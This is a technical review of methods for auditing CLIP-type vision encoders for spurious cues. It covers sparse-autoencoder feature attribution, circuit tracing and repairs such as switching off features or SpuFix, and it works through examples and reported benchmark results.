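By the last layer, the class token holds everything that attention has brought in from the patches. An SAE trained on that final state can therefore include cues that an MLP replacement leaves to attention. It doesn't show which patch or layer a cue came from, but auditors can use it to list the features behind a prediction and check for any that seem out of place. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) did this for four sizes of CLIP image encoder (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14), using versions trained on newer web collections, such as LAION-2B and DataComp, instead of OpenAI's originals. Each SAE had 30,000 features, with at most 64 active at once, and was trained on ImageNet's training images.

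### From activity to influence

A feature can be very active without affecting the score of a given class. To estimate its influence, Dreyer and colleagues adapted attribution patching, a method from language-model research that approximates the effect of ablation.

Only a few operations separate the final class token from the prediction. A LayerNorm step subtracts the average of the token's entries, rescales the token to a standard length, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned bias. A matrix then projects the result to the size of the text vectors, and CLIP computes the cosine. If the bias is small enough to ignore, everything except the rescaling is linear, and rescaling a vector doesn't change its cosine with anything. So the image vector points in the same direction as

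$$u = \sum_j f_j\, w_j + r$$

where $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $w_j$ is what the feature's direction becomes after these linear steps, and $r$ contains the SAE's constant vector and error term. The score for text $t$ is $y = \cos(u, t)$. Setting $f_j$ to zero changes it by approximately the activation times the gradient, and the quotient rule gives

$$R_j \approx f_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_j} = \frac{f_j\,\|w_j\|}{\|u\|}\Big[\cos(w_j, t) - y\,\cos(w_j, u)\Big]$$

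The first term in the brackets, $\cos(w_j, t)$, is the logit lens, an older and simpler measure. It is the score the text would get if feature $j$ were the only thing in the image vector, so it is the same for every image. The attribution $R_j$ adds the factor in front of the brackets, which measures how large the feature is in this image, and the second term inside them, which corrects for the feature's overlap with the rest of the image vector.

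The invented features below show the difference for an image whose score is 0.25.

| Feature | Size relative to image vector | Cosine with text (logit lens) | Cosine with image vector | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.0175 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.0050 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.0035 |

The logit lens ranks C first, although C is barely present in the image. B has a positive logit lens score but a negative attribution, because it moves the image vector mostly in directions unrelated to the text. Recomputing the cosine without B gives about 0.254, a rise of 0.004, which is close to the estimate.

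The attribution explains only one class's score. For the mug with "clock" written on it, an auditor would want each feature's attribution for "clock" minus its attribution for "mug".

### Deletion and insertion tests

Dreyer and colleagues tested several ways of ranking features on ViT-L/14, using 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. In the deletion test, they set the top ten features to zero one by one and plotted the cosine with the correct class name. A good ranking makes the cosine fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. In the insertion test, they started with all features at zero and restored them in ranked order, so a larger area is better. These areas, computed with the cosine in percent, are a different quantity from the AUC for separating two sets of images.

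For deletion, where lower is better, activation times gradient scored 16.76, the logit lens 20.02 and a random order more than 25. Multiplying the logit lens by the activation did about as well as using the gradient, so most of the improvement came from accounting for how strongly each feature activates. The correction for overlap seems to matter more for insertion, where higher is better and this simpler product often did worse than the gradient-based rankings. For insertion, a random order scored 9.96, activation alone 19.55 and integrated gradients 23.14. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over ten steps, which takes about ten times as much computation. In the two largest encoders, some of the most active features contributed nothing to the correct class or lowered its score.

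No layer after the last block can compensate for a missing feature, so self-repair does not distort these tests. When an auditor wants one ranking for a whole class, the results depend on which images are used. When Dreyer and colleagues averaged attributions over 500 random images instead of images from that class, the gradient rankings became much worse and the logit lens performed best.

### Two ways to search for unexpected features

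The first search looks for features that matter to a prediction but don't match what the auditor expects. It needs a name for each feature. Dreyer and colleagues collected the images that activated a feature most, passed them through a separate CLIP model called MobileCLIP-S2, and averaged the resulting vectors to get $m_j$. They then scored each candidate label $t$ as

$$s_j(t) = \cos(m_j, t) - \cos(m_j, t_{\text{empty}})$$

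where $t_{\text{empty}}$ is the vector of an empty prompt. The label with the highest score becomes the feature's name. A feature is suspicious if its attribution is above one threshold and its match with the expected label is below another.

For the second search, no names are needed. It compares a feature's attribution on a new image with its usual attribution on images of the class:

$$z = \frac{R_j(x_{\text{test}}, t) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

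Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation over the class's own training images. Dreyer and colleagues used about 200 images per class. They then took images from other classes that scored highly for this class (above the class's mean score minus 1.5 standard deviations) and flagged features with $z$ above 3.

Suppose the class is "crane", the bird, and photographs of cranes have a mean cosine of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The search covers other images that score above 0.25. A photograph of a building site scores 0.27, and a feature for steel lattices contributes 0.021 of that. On the bird photographs, this feature contributed 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, so $z$ is 10 and the search flags it. A feature for long, thin shapes contributes more, 0.040, but it contributed 0.030 on average for the birds, with a standard deviation of 0.010,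 so its $z$ is only 1 and the search does not flag it.

Most attributions of sparse features are zero, so their distribution is far from normal. If it were normal, a $z$ above 3 would occur by chance about once in 740 cases. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the central limit theorem justifies the threshold when the sample is large enough, but that theorem concerns averages, and the search applies the threshold to single images. False alarms are probably common, so it is essential that people inspect the flagged features in the next step. The paper does not report how many features the inspectors rejected, so it is hard to estimate how much work the screening saves.

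### What the searches found

In ViT-L/14, 17,455 of the 30,000 features were active on at least 20 images, which Dreyer and colleagues considered enough to study them. Most of these had low clarity, meaning they were hard to interpret. Clarity is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature most, again measured with MobileCLIP-S2. It correlated at 0.75 with how strongly the feature responded to those images. This helps an audit because strong features are also the most likely to have a large attribution. However, a shortcut spread over many weak features would be difficult to recognise.

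The SAE features covered 5,363 different labels, compared with fewer than 500 for directions from principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main axes of variation in data. ViT-H/14 had over 20% more distinct concepts than ViT-B/16.

For the first search, Dreyer and colleagues used strong activation instead of attribution and compared features with the category names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Those that matched no category well included features for clip art, game renderings, maps of US states, image captions, watermarks, car logos and the character "O" or "0". This shows that the encoder represents watermarks strongly in its final layer, but not that watermarks change any prediction.

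The second search, run on ViT-B/16, led to four kinds of failure:

- 76 cases involved words with several meanings, such as "crane".
- 78 involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", where an image can match part of the name.
- 21 involved text in the image.
- 57 involved spurious visual cues.

Two thirds of these 232 cases therefore come from ambiguous class names, which an auditor can change without modifying the image encoder. It is less clear how many of the spurious cues are new. The test set for them includes 50 artefacts that Neuhaus and colleagues found in ImageNet in 2023, and it is unclear whether the 57 spurious cues include them. If they do, the search added only seven.

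### Text prompts compared with trained classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues turned these cases into a benchmark. For each case, they collected the misleading images that strongly activated the flagged feature. They measured how well a classifier's scores separated these images from true images of the class, and called this the spurious AUC. The valid AUC used images of all the other classes instead of the misleading ones. They compared zero-shot classification with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors.

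Text prompts resisted spurious cues better than the linear classifiers did, but they did significantly worse with ambiguous names and text in images. The classifiers' training on labelled photographs could explain both results. A linear classifier that learns "crane" from photographs of birds doesn't confuse the bird with the machine, but it also learns whatever else those photographs have in common, such as a background.

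The choice of images probably exaggerates the contrast. The search selected images of building cranes and printed words because text prompts had scored them too highly, which puts text prompts at a disadvantage. The 50 known artefacts came from a search for harmful cues in ImageNet, whose labels were used to train the linear classifiers, so those images put the classifiers at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would also collect the linear classifiers' mistakes in the same way.

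Larger encoders generally had higher spurious and valid AUCs, although they still made all four kinds of error. Size may not be the only reason for the higher AUCs, since ViT-H/14 was trained on a different dataset than ViT-L/14.

Richer prompts helped with only some failures. The table gives the change in spurious AUC, with standard errors, from adding templates such as "an image of a …", using ImageNet's full class description instead of its first word or phrase, and doing both.

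| Failure | Templates | Fuller description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 0.020 ± 0.032 | 0.135 ± 0.028 | 0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound nouns | −0.001 ± 0.022 | 0.060 ± 0.020 | 0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Text in images | 0.063 ± 0.033 | 0.068 ± 0.038 | 0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious visual cues | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

A fuller description helps specify which kind of crane the user means, so the gain for ambiguous words is unsurprising. For text in images, Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt weakens the match with a short printed word. The gain from templates alone is less than two standard errors, but the combined gain is fairly convincing. None of the prompts helped with spurious visual cues. If a fuller class name doesn't remove a failure, the auditor has some reason to look for the cause in the image encoder.

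### Cues that are too common to stand out

The second search has a blind spot for the most familiar kind of shortcut. Suppose a cue adds an amount $c$ to the score in a share $p$ of the class's own images and nothing in the others. Its mean attribution is $pc$ and its standard deviation is $c\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If the cue adds the same amount $c$ to an image of another class, then

$$z = \frac{c - pc}{c\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

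This is above 3 only if $p$ is below 10%. A background that appears in most images of a class counts as normal, so the search flags it only if its effect is unusually large.

Such backgrounds are easy to find in ImageNet. Choi and Lim (2025) estimate in *ConceptScope* that about 75% of its photographs of leatherback turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater. With $p$ at 0.75, an empty beach that CLIP misclassified as a turtle would have a $z$ of about 0.6. The first search might not help either, because ImageNet has a category for seashores, so a beach feature would match a known label unless the auditor compared it only with "leatherback turtle".

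ConceptScope looks for exactly these common cues. Choi and Lim trained an SAE on the tokens of CLIP's ViT-L/14 and used each feature's activation on the patches to locate it in the picture. For each class, the method then has three steps:

1. It masks the region where the feature is active and divides the original score for the class by the new one. This ratio is the feature's necessity.
2. It keeps only that region and divides the new score by the original. This is the feature's sufficiency.
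3. It averages the two. Features well above the class's average count as part of the object, and the rest as context. A context feature counts as a bias if its mean activation in the class is more than one standard deviation above that of the other context features.

In an invented example, an image of a turtle on a beach scores 0.30 for "sea turtle". Masking the shell lowers the score to 0.20, and the shell alone scores 0.27, so the shell's average is (0.30/0.20 + 0.27/0.30) / 2 = 1.2. Masking the sand lowers the score only to 0.29, and the sand alone scores 0.18, so its average is about 0.82. The shell is likely to count as part of the object and the sand as context. If sand is very common in the class, it is also a bias.

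ConceptScope detected the known link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. But its definition of bias is rather broad. It compares a feature with other features in the same class, not with the same feature in other classes, so a cue such as open sky could count as a bias for many classes. Choi and Lim also aim to describe datasets, and a common background in the data doesn't prove that CLIP relies on it. An auditor could combine the two approaches by computing attributions for ConceptScope's common cues on images where the object is absent.

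Masking can also test reliance on backgrounds without a sparse dictionary. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, group an image's patches by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings, mask each group and measure how the prediction changes. This identifies an influential region but doesn't give the auditor a feature to edit. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) instead scores the SAE features of several CLIP encoders by how much they depend on context. The score could help auditors decide which features to inspect first but doesn't show whether a feature is spurious.

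### Using one CLIP model to name another's features

Automatic naming makes it feasible to screen thousands of features, but the naming model may share the faults of the encoder it helps to audit. For example, a feature might respond to the printed word "taxi", and its top-activating images would show signs and stickers with that word. If the naming model also reads text, it may label the feature "taxi". An auditor looking for unexpected influences on the class "taxi" would then miss the error, because the label matches the class.

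Text in an image misleads many CLIP-type models. In *SCAM*, a handwritten word on a note beside an object lowered the accuracy of 99 such models by 26 percentage points on average. The choice of model for naming features can matter, since ViT-B/16 encoders trained on different datasets had accuracies between 68% and 92% on the same images. An auditor could also cover any text in the images that activate a feature most and name the feature again. If the label changes, the feature probably responds to writing.

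The second search avoids the problem at first, because it compares attributions and uses no names. ConceptScope also avoids part of it, because it sorts features without using the descriptions that the language model GPT-4o writes for human readers. The sorting does use CLIP's own scores, however, so a masked patch that contains a printed class name could still look like part of the object.

The naming method and the clarity score come from SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues developed for the neurons of image classifiers (*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, 2025). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in August 2025 (Fraunhofer HHI, 2025). In user studies with more than 218 participants, the automatic measures of clarity, similarity and mixed meaning correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. This supports using them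 for ordinary visual concepts, but it is weaker evidence for features that respond to text. A person would notice that the images share a word, while a CLIP model might respond to what the word means.

### From a list of features to a repair

An auditor using SemanticLens lists valid and spurious concepts for a class. For "ox", the valid concepts include curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious ones include palm trees and carts. SemanticLens compares each neuron's average image vector with both lists, and a separate attribution method measures how much the neuron contributes to the class. A person inspects the neurons that match neither list.

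In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, neurons important for predicting "ox" responded to palm trees, carts and Indian people. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues checked the effect with generated images that contained these cues but no ox. When the generated images contained only one cue, images of real oxen almost always scored higher for "ox" than the generated ones (AUC above 0.98). With all three cues together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five predictions for over half the generated images, so testing each cue separately would have made the problem look minor. In an audit of 26 more classes, every class had some influential neurons for spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

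Dreyer, Berend and colleagues tested two ways to repair a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, that they had trained to distinguish melanoma from other skin conditions. They identified 40 of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer as responding to artefacts such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. In the first repair, they removed these neurons. In the second, they retrained the network without the affected photographs and added artificial artefacts to the remaining ones at random, so that artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis. The network is a supervised classifier, so the results don't show how often CLIP makes the same mistakes, but the test of repair is relevant to any screening method.

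Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images. But when the researchers added the artefacts to test images, the network without the 40 neurons was almost as sensitive to them as before. A red tint still reduced its accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%, and only retraining greatly reduced the effect. The labelled neurons had evidently encoded only part of the cue. Sparse features may separate such cues more cleanly, but their labels could be incomplete in the same way. *From What to How* reports one repair, to a melanoma classifier built on a medical CLIP model. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues also retrained that classifier instead of switching off the feature they had found.

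## Tracing circuits from single images to spurious cues

Removing the artefact neurons largely failed to repair the skin-lesion classifier. Kim, Kim and colleagues had more success with sparse features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). For each of seven ImageNet classes, they traced the features behind one prediction, identified a feature that represented a spurious cue, and switched it off. The model then separated the cue from the class more reliably and lost almost no overall accuracy. However, the model was almost certainly a supervised classifier, so the method still needs to be tested on CLIP.

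### Building a circuit from one image

To include the effects of attention, Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer of three vision transformers: CLIP's ViT-B/16, a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled photographs, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions. The SAEs they selected left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. People named 200 features per layer in each model, which avoids the risk that a naming model shares CLIP's faults.

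The residual replacement model is a graph with a node for every feature and one for each layer's SAE error. Edges connect only neighbouring layers. ViT-B/16 has 196 patches and a class token, so connecting features token by token would involve almost 39,000 token pairs between two layers. Kim and colleagues instead average each feature over all tokens and combine the effects of all token pairs into one edge. This makes the graph small enough to read, but it no longer shows which patch a cue came from or when it reached the class token.

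They estimate the importance of an edge by attribution patching:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

Here $u$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $u'$ its median over the dataset, $d$ the activation of the later feature, and $m$ the score of the class minus the average score of all classes. Suppose a soil feature is 4.4 above its median, each unit of the soil feature adds 0.5 to a field feature, and each unit of the field feature adds 0.1 to the score for "tractor". The edge from soil to field then has an importance of 4.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.22.

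The search for a circuit runs backwards from the prediction:

1. In the last layer, keep the $k$ features with the largest effect on the class score.
2. In the layer before, add up each feature's edges to the features already kept, and keep the $k$ features with the largest totals.
3. Repeat this until the first layer.

The invented example below has three layers and $k = 2$. In layer 3, the effects on the score are 0.50 for the tractor feature, 0.30 for the field feature and 0.20 for the sky feature, so the search keeps tractor and field.

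| Feature | Edges to the next layer | Total to kept features | Total to all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2: soil | tractor 0.18, field 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Layer 2: wheel | tractor 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Layer 2: cloud | tractor 0.02, field 0.06, sky 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Layer 1: brown | soil 0.30, wheel 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Layer 1: curve | soil 0.02, wheel 0.17, cloud 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
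| Layer 1: blue | soil 0.03, cloud 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The search keeps soil and wheel in layer 2, and brown and curve in layer 1. An older rule, which ranks features by their edges to everything in the next layer, would have chosen cloud over wheel, even though most of cloud's influence goes through a sky feature that is not in the circuit. The choice of layer also matters for a repair. If an auditor switched off the field feature in layer 3, soil would still add 0.18 through the tractor feature. Switching off soil in layer 2 would remove its influence through both field and tractor.

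Circuit tracing depends on good gradients, but gradients in vision transformers are noisy. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe gradient-based estimates as faster but less accurate than ablating features one at a time. Kim and colleagues adapted a correction called LibraGrad, which prunes and rescales some backward paths through operations such as attention and layer normalisation. With the correction, the contributions of a layer's features, its error and a bias term add up to the model's output. Kim and colleagues leave out the bias term, which reflects interactions between features. Combining the token pairs made the calculation about 200 times faster, so tracing a circuit takes a few seconds per image.

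The graph includes attention's effects but doesn't explain them. If LibraGrad prunes the paths through the attention weights, the circuit will also miss cues that work by attracting attention, as a written word might. Circuits between attention heads, which other researchers have traced in OpenCLIP (an open-source version of CLIP), are better suited to studying how attention affects the output.

### How much of the prediction a circuit explains

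Kim and colleagues tested their circuits on 1,500 random images from ImageNet's validation set. Their main measure is faithfulness, the share of the model's score that the circuit reproduces:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $G$ is the full graph, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ an empty circuit. If the full graph scores 10, the empty circuit 2 and the traced circuit 8, faithfulness is 6/8, or 75%.

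Completeness applies the same formula to the full graph after removing the circuit by setting its features to their medians. If the score falls to 3, completeness is 1/8. Low values are good because they mean little of the prediction survives without the circuit. Kim and colleagues report one minus this value, which is 87.5% in this example.

Causality measures whether the connections inside the circuit are real. The test is to ablate the circuit's features in one layer and measure how far the activations of its later features fall. If ablation lowers a tractor feature from 5 to 3 and a field feature from 2 to 1, the average relative fall is 45%.

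| Circuit | Faithfulness, CLIP | Faithfulness, supervised model | One minus completeness, CLIP | Causality, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 27.0 | 30.2 | 84.4 | 31.1 |
| Naive circuit (older ranking rule, ordinary gradients) | 50.7 | 64.9 | 99.3 | 40.3 |
| With backward selection | 52.2 | 74.2 | 99.2 | 43.0 |
| With gradient correction as well | 82.3 | 94.1 | 99.7 | 53.8 |
| Same method with neurons | 32.4 | 61.4 | 95.4 | – |

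Nearly all of CLIP's improvement in faithfulness came from the gradient correction. The new selection rule added only 1.5 points, compared with 9.3 for the supervised model. Sparse features were also far better units than neurons, whose circuits in CLIP were barely more faithful than random ones. Completeness is a less informative measure of quality, since even random features scored 84.4.

The method still explains CLIP less well than it explains the supervised model, and Kim and colleagues do not give a reason. The dense activations that Joseph and colleagues found in CLIP may be part of the reason, because a circuit with few features leaves out more when activations are dense.

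Each faithfulness value in the table is an area under a curve over many circuit sizes, from no features to all of them, so a value of 82.3 does not mean that a small circuit reproduces 82.3% of CLIP's score. The circuits that Kim and colleagues inspect by eye have only three features per layer. Their metric also counts any faithfulness above 100% as 100%, so a circuit could exceed the model's score by leaving out features that count against the class and still be rated fully faithful.

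For comparison, they rebuilt an earlier method for convolutional networks that selects features by their influence on the next layers. The circuits it found in CLIP had slightly higher causality (55.1) but a faithfulness of only 36.7. Causal connections between features are evidently not enough to explain the prediction.

### Graffiti and freight cars

Kim and colleagues then looked for known shortcuts in circuits with three features per layer. For an image from the "freight car" class, the circuit's last layer, layer 10, contained a feature for freight cars. Features for graffiti, containers and wheels in layer 9 fed into it. Containers and wheels are parts of a freight car, but graffiti also appears on walls and bridges. Kim and colleagues concluded from this circuit that the model gives considerable weight to graffiti.

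The circuit also includes a container and wheels, so the graph alone cannot show whether graffiti would be enough to produce the prediction. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) had already tested this with photographs in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the class even when the object is absent. Among 625 images that a ResNet-50 had classified as freight cars and that strongly activated its graffiti component, they found 179 that contained no freight car but were also labelled "freight car" by three other classifiers. The circuit adds a probable path through the network for this error and identifies a feature that could be switched off.

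Neuhaus and colleagues found such cues without a sparse dictionary. For each class, they took the ResNet-50's activations just before the output, weighted them by their effect on the class score, and applied principal component analysis. This splits the score into a constant plus one contribution per component. A researcher inspected ten components for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features in 233 classes remained.

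From these, they built Spurious ImageNet, a benchmark with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. Each photograph shows the cue but not the object. The benchmark's score is the AUC for separating real images of the class from images with only the cue. A classifier that ignores the cue should score close to 1.

The way the photographs were selected makes the benchmark harder for some models than others. It includes only photographs that at least two of four classifiers misclassified, and all four were convolutional networks. Vision transformers may score better partly because the photographs were not chosen to fool them.

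Neuhaus and colleagues also proposed a repair, SpuFix, which subtracts a spurious component's contribution whenever it raises the class score:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\}$$

Here $f_k$ is the score of class $k$, $S_k$ is its set of spurious components, and $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ is the contribution of component $l$ to the score. If graffiti contributes 3 of the 12 points in a freight-car score, the repaired score is 9. Applying SpuFix to another model means finding, for each spurious component, the direction in that model's activations that varies most closely with it over the class's training images. This requires no new labels or retraining.

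### Switching off one feature per class

Kim and colleagues used seven classes that Neuhaus and colleagues had listed. For each class, they traced one image that contained the cue and chose one feature by hand. All seven features were in layer 9:

- bird feeder for hummingbird
- graffiti for freight car
- eucalyptus for koala
- water jet for fireboat
- label for hard disc
- house and river for gondola
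- tennis court and player for racket

They then switched these features off and measured the result on ImageNet and on the images with only the cue.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC over seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| With the chosen features switched off | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

An image with only the cue outscored a real image of the class in 14.6% of pairs before the repair and 9.6% after it. This drop is about four fifths of the one from SpuFix, which uses all of a class's training images. Kim and colleagues call SpuFix an upper bound, but a better repair could exceed it.

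This is good evidence that a feature found in one image can affect other images in the same class. It is weaker evidence that the method discovers shortcuts, because Kim and colleagues already knew which cue to look for and chose images that contained it. They also average the gain over only seven classes, so one or two large improvements could account for much of it.

These seven classes seem unusually easy to repair. SpuFix raised their mean AUC by 0.063, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues found gains of only 0.009 and 0.008 over all 100 classes for two supervised ViT-B models. The seven do not include flagpoles (confused with US flags) or bookshops (confused with storefronts), which Neuhaus and colleagues highlighted as still strongly affected even in models trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

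The repair may also cause errors that are not visible in the overall accuracy figures. SpuFix changes the score of one class, whereas switching off a feature in layer 9 changes everything that later layers compute from it. The water-jet feature could help the model recognise fountains, which are also an ImageNet class. A fall of 0.001 in accuracy is equivalent to about 50 of the 50,000 validation images, the number in each class. Measuring accuracy for fountains and other related classes would show whether the repair had moved the errors to them.

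### Which model was repaired

The results table calls the repaired model "ViT", the short name Kim and colleagues use for the supervised model. Its accuracy before the repair, 84.9%, also fits a supervised classifier and is well above that of OpenAI's zero-shot CLIP. In the appendix, Kim and colleagues list the seven features but report no separate repair of CLIP or DINOv2.

The results for CLIP consist of the measurements in the first results table and four example circuits, and don't include a repair. The circuit for a wall clock goes from numbers to tick marks, then to a round clock and finally to clocks in general. The circuit for a tennis ball includes background features in its early layers. These are plausible accounts of how CLIP recognises the objects, but nobody switched off the background features to see whether the predictions depended on them.

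The examples also suggest that switching off a feature to repair one class could harm another, since the same CLIP feature for buttons appears in the circuits for a mobile phone and an oscilloscope.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* comes closest to testing CLIP with its ImageNet classifiers built on CLIP-type encoders. For one based on ViT-L/14, SpuFix raised the mean AUC only from 0.912 to 0.914. We can infer little from this about zero-shot CLIP, where the class scores come from text. Testing zero-shot CLIP would be a fairly small experiment, since Kim and colleagues have already trained SAEs for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and Spurious ImageNet supplies the test images.

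### The six-fingered hand

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues traced circuits in a larger system, Google's Gemma-3-4B, which answers questions about images. Its image encoder, SigLIP, is related to CLIP and was also trained on pairs of images and text. SigLIP divides a picture into 4,096 patches, which the system pools into 256 image tokens. A 34-layer language model then processes these tokens together with the question.

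The transcoders replace only the language model's MLP blocks, so Yang and colleagues did not trace the image encoder. Every circuit starts at the encoder's 256 output tokens. To interpret features in the language model, they used attention maps from the encoder's last layers, but they acknowledge that these maps sometimes miss the relevant region.

In one case, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of fingers in a picture of a six-fingered hand. It answered five and scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. In the graph, Yang and colleagues found a direct path from the image tokens to the answer "5" through a feature that combined the appearance of a hand with the number five. They found no feature for six or for six objects. The model seems to have used the usual number of fingers instead of counting, much as a classifier might use graffiti to recognise a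 freight car.

It is unclear where the information about the sixth finger was lost. On a simple addition problem, the same language model had features that responded to groups of three objects, so it can represent some counts. Yang and colleagues therefore suspect that SigLIP failed to encode the extra finger, but they say the language model may have ignored it. A simple classifier trained on the image tokens of five- and six-fingered hands could help decide between these explanations. If it could tell new pictures of them apart, the information would have reached the language model.

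In another case, the model received a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". Yang and colleagues suppressed the features for the appearance of Mars and activated features from a circuit for Earth. Later features and the final output changed to Earth. This supports their reading of the circuit, although they intervened on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, not on the original.

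These are case reports from one model. People grouped the features by hand, which Yang and colleagues say makes quantitative evaluation difficult. Building a graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, and interpreting about 1,000 features took 20 hours of processor time. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also traces paths from image patches to words, and finds that nouns and adjectives in captions depend on small parts of the picture. Such paths can help locate a fault, but an auditor of CLIP needs to examine the part of the computation that comes before them.

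### From one image to a whole class

A circuit describes one prediction on one image. To measure how much circuits overlap, Kim and colleagues compared the 100 most important features per layer in pairs of images. Images of the same class shared more features in later layers, while images of different classes still shared few. A late feature such as graffiti is therefore more likely than an early feature, such as a colour or an edge, to matter for other images of the same class. All seven successful repairs used late features.

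Kim and colleagues warn that a model may use different pathways to classify images of the same class. They advise against simply averaging the circuits, since the average might not describe any real pathway. A safer method is to use one circuit to propose a feature, then measure that feature's effect across many other images, with and without the cue.

If the circuit for one image contains no suspicious feature, that is weak evidence that the model uses no shortcut for the class. Neuhaus and colleagues found a clearly visible bird feeder in only 15% of the hummingbird training images, so an auditor who traced one at random would probably see a circuit without the feeder. Ten random images would have about an 80% chance of including at least one feeder, and a 95% chance would take 19 images. Tracing images that the model wrongly classifies as hummingbirds would probably reveal the cue sooner.

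## Background and demographic cues in labelled benchmarks

Labelled benchmarks don't depend on which images an auditor traces, but they only cover cues that someone has already identified. Each image is labelled for both its class and the cue, so the auditor can compare worst-group accuracy before and after a repair. Joseph and colleagues tested sparse features this way on Waterbirds and CelebA.

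### Four groups per benchmark

The Waterbirds images are composites of bird photographs and separate photographs of places. For CelebA, Joseph and colleagues used CLIP to sort the celebrities' faces by gender and treated blond hair as the cue. They note that gender is not binary, and say they follow the benchmark's labels because other researchers do.

| Benchmark | Cue fits the class | Cue conflicts with the class |
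|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | water bird on water; land bird on land | water bird on land; land bird on water |
| CelebA | blond woman; man without blond hair | blond man; woman without blond hair |

In Waterbirds, each background predicts one class. In CelebA, blond hair is strong evidence for "female", but other hair colours are only weak evidence for "male", because most of the women aren't blond either.

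### Selecting and switching off features

Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs with 49,152 features on the residual stream at each layer of ViT-B/32. They trained some on ImageNet and others on the benchmark images. To find the features for a cue, they split the training images into a set with the cue, $D_A$, and a set without it, $D_{\bar A}$. At layer $l$ they selected

$$F^{l} = \Big\{\, j \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\big[f_j^{l}(x)\big] > \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\bar A}}\big[f_j^{l}(x)\big] + \tau \,\Big\}$$

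where $f_j^l(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $\tau$ is a threshold. If a feature's mean activation is 0.60 on blond people and 0.10 on everyone else, the gap is 0.50, and the rule selects the feature at any threshold below that.

They chose the threshold separately for each layer:

1. Try values of $\tau$ between 0.000001 and 1. Each value gives a different set of features.
2. Set all the features in a set to zero at that layer, and measure accuracy for each group on labelled validation images.
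3. Keep the best threshold and apply its features to the test images.

The strict rule selects the threshold that maximises both overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed rule prioritises the worst group and lets each other group lose up to four percentage points of accuracy. As controls, Joseph and colleagues applied the same procedure to the encoder's own neurons and also switched off random SAE features.

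The table shows the highest worst-group accuracy over all layers and SAEs, in percent, with the overall accuracy from the same run.

| Features switched off | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.78 | 77.78 | 68.81 | 22.43 |
| SAE features, strict rule | 93.61 | 81.11 | 68.99 | 24.61 |
| SAE features, relaxed rule | 94.72 | 86.67 | 70.07 | 36.60 |
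| Neurons, strict rule | 92.78 | 78.89 | 68.81 | 22.43 |
| Neurons, relaxed rule | 93.47 | 80.56 | 68.81 | 22.43 |
| Random SAE features, relaxed rule | 92.92 | 78.89 | 68.83 | 22.59 |

On CelebA, the gain is small but probably real. Under the strict rule, every layer had at least one SAE that raised worst-group accuracy. None of the 58 combinations of layer and SAE lowered it, and random features never changed it. The percentages fit a worst group of 180 images, so the rise from 77.78% to 81.11% means six more correct answers. The relaxed rule gives 16 more, and the rise in overall accuracy suggests that the other groups lost very little. These are the best of many test results, so gains on new images would probably be somewhat smaller.

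The results on Waterbirds are much weaker. The strict rule raised worst-group accuracy at only five of the 12 layers, and the largest gain was about 14 images out of 642. The paper's main results table lists this gain alongside an overall accuracy of 71.95%, but that figure comes from a different SAE, which lowered worst-group accuracy. SAEs trained on Waterbirds itself made no difference under the strict rule.

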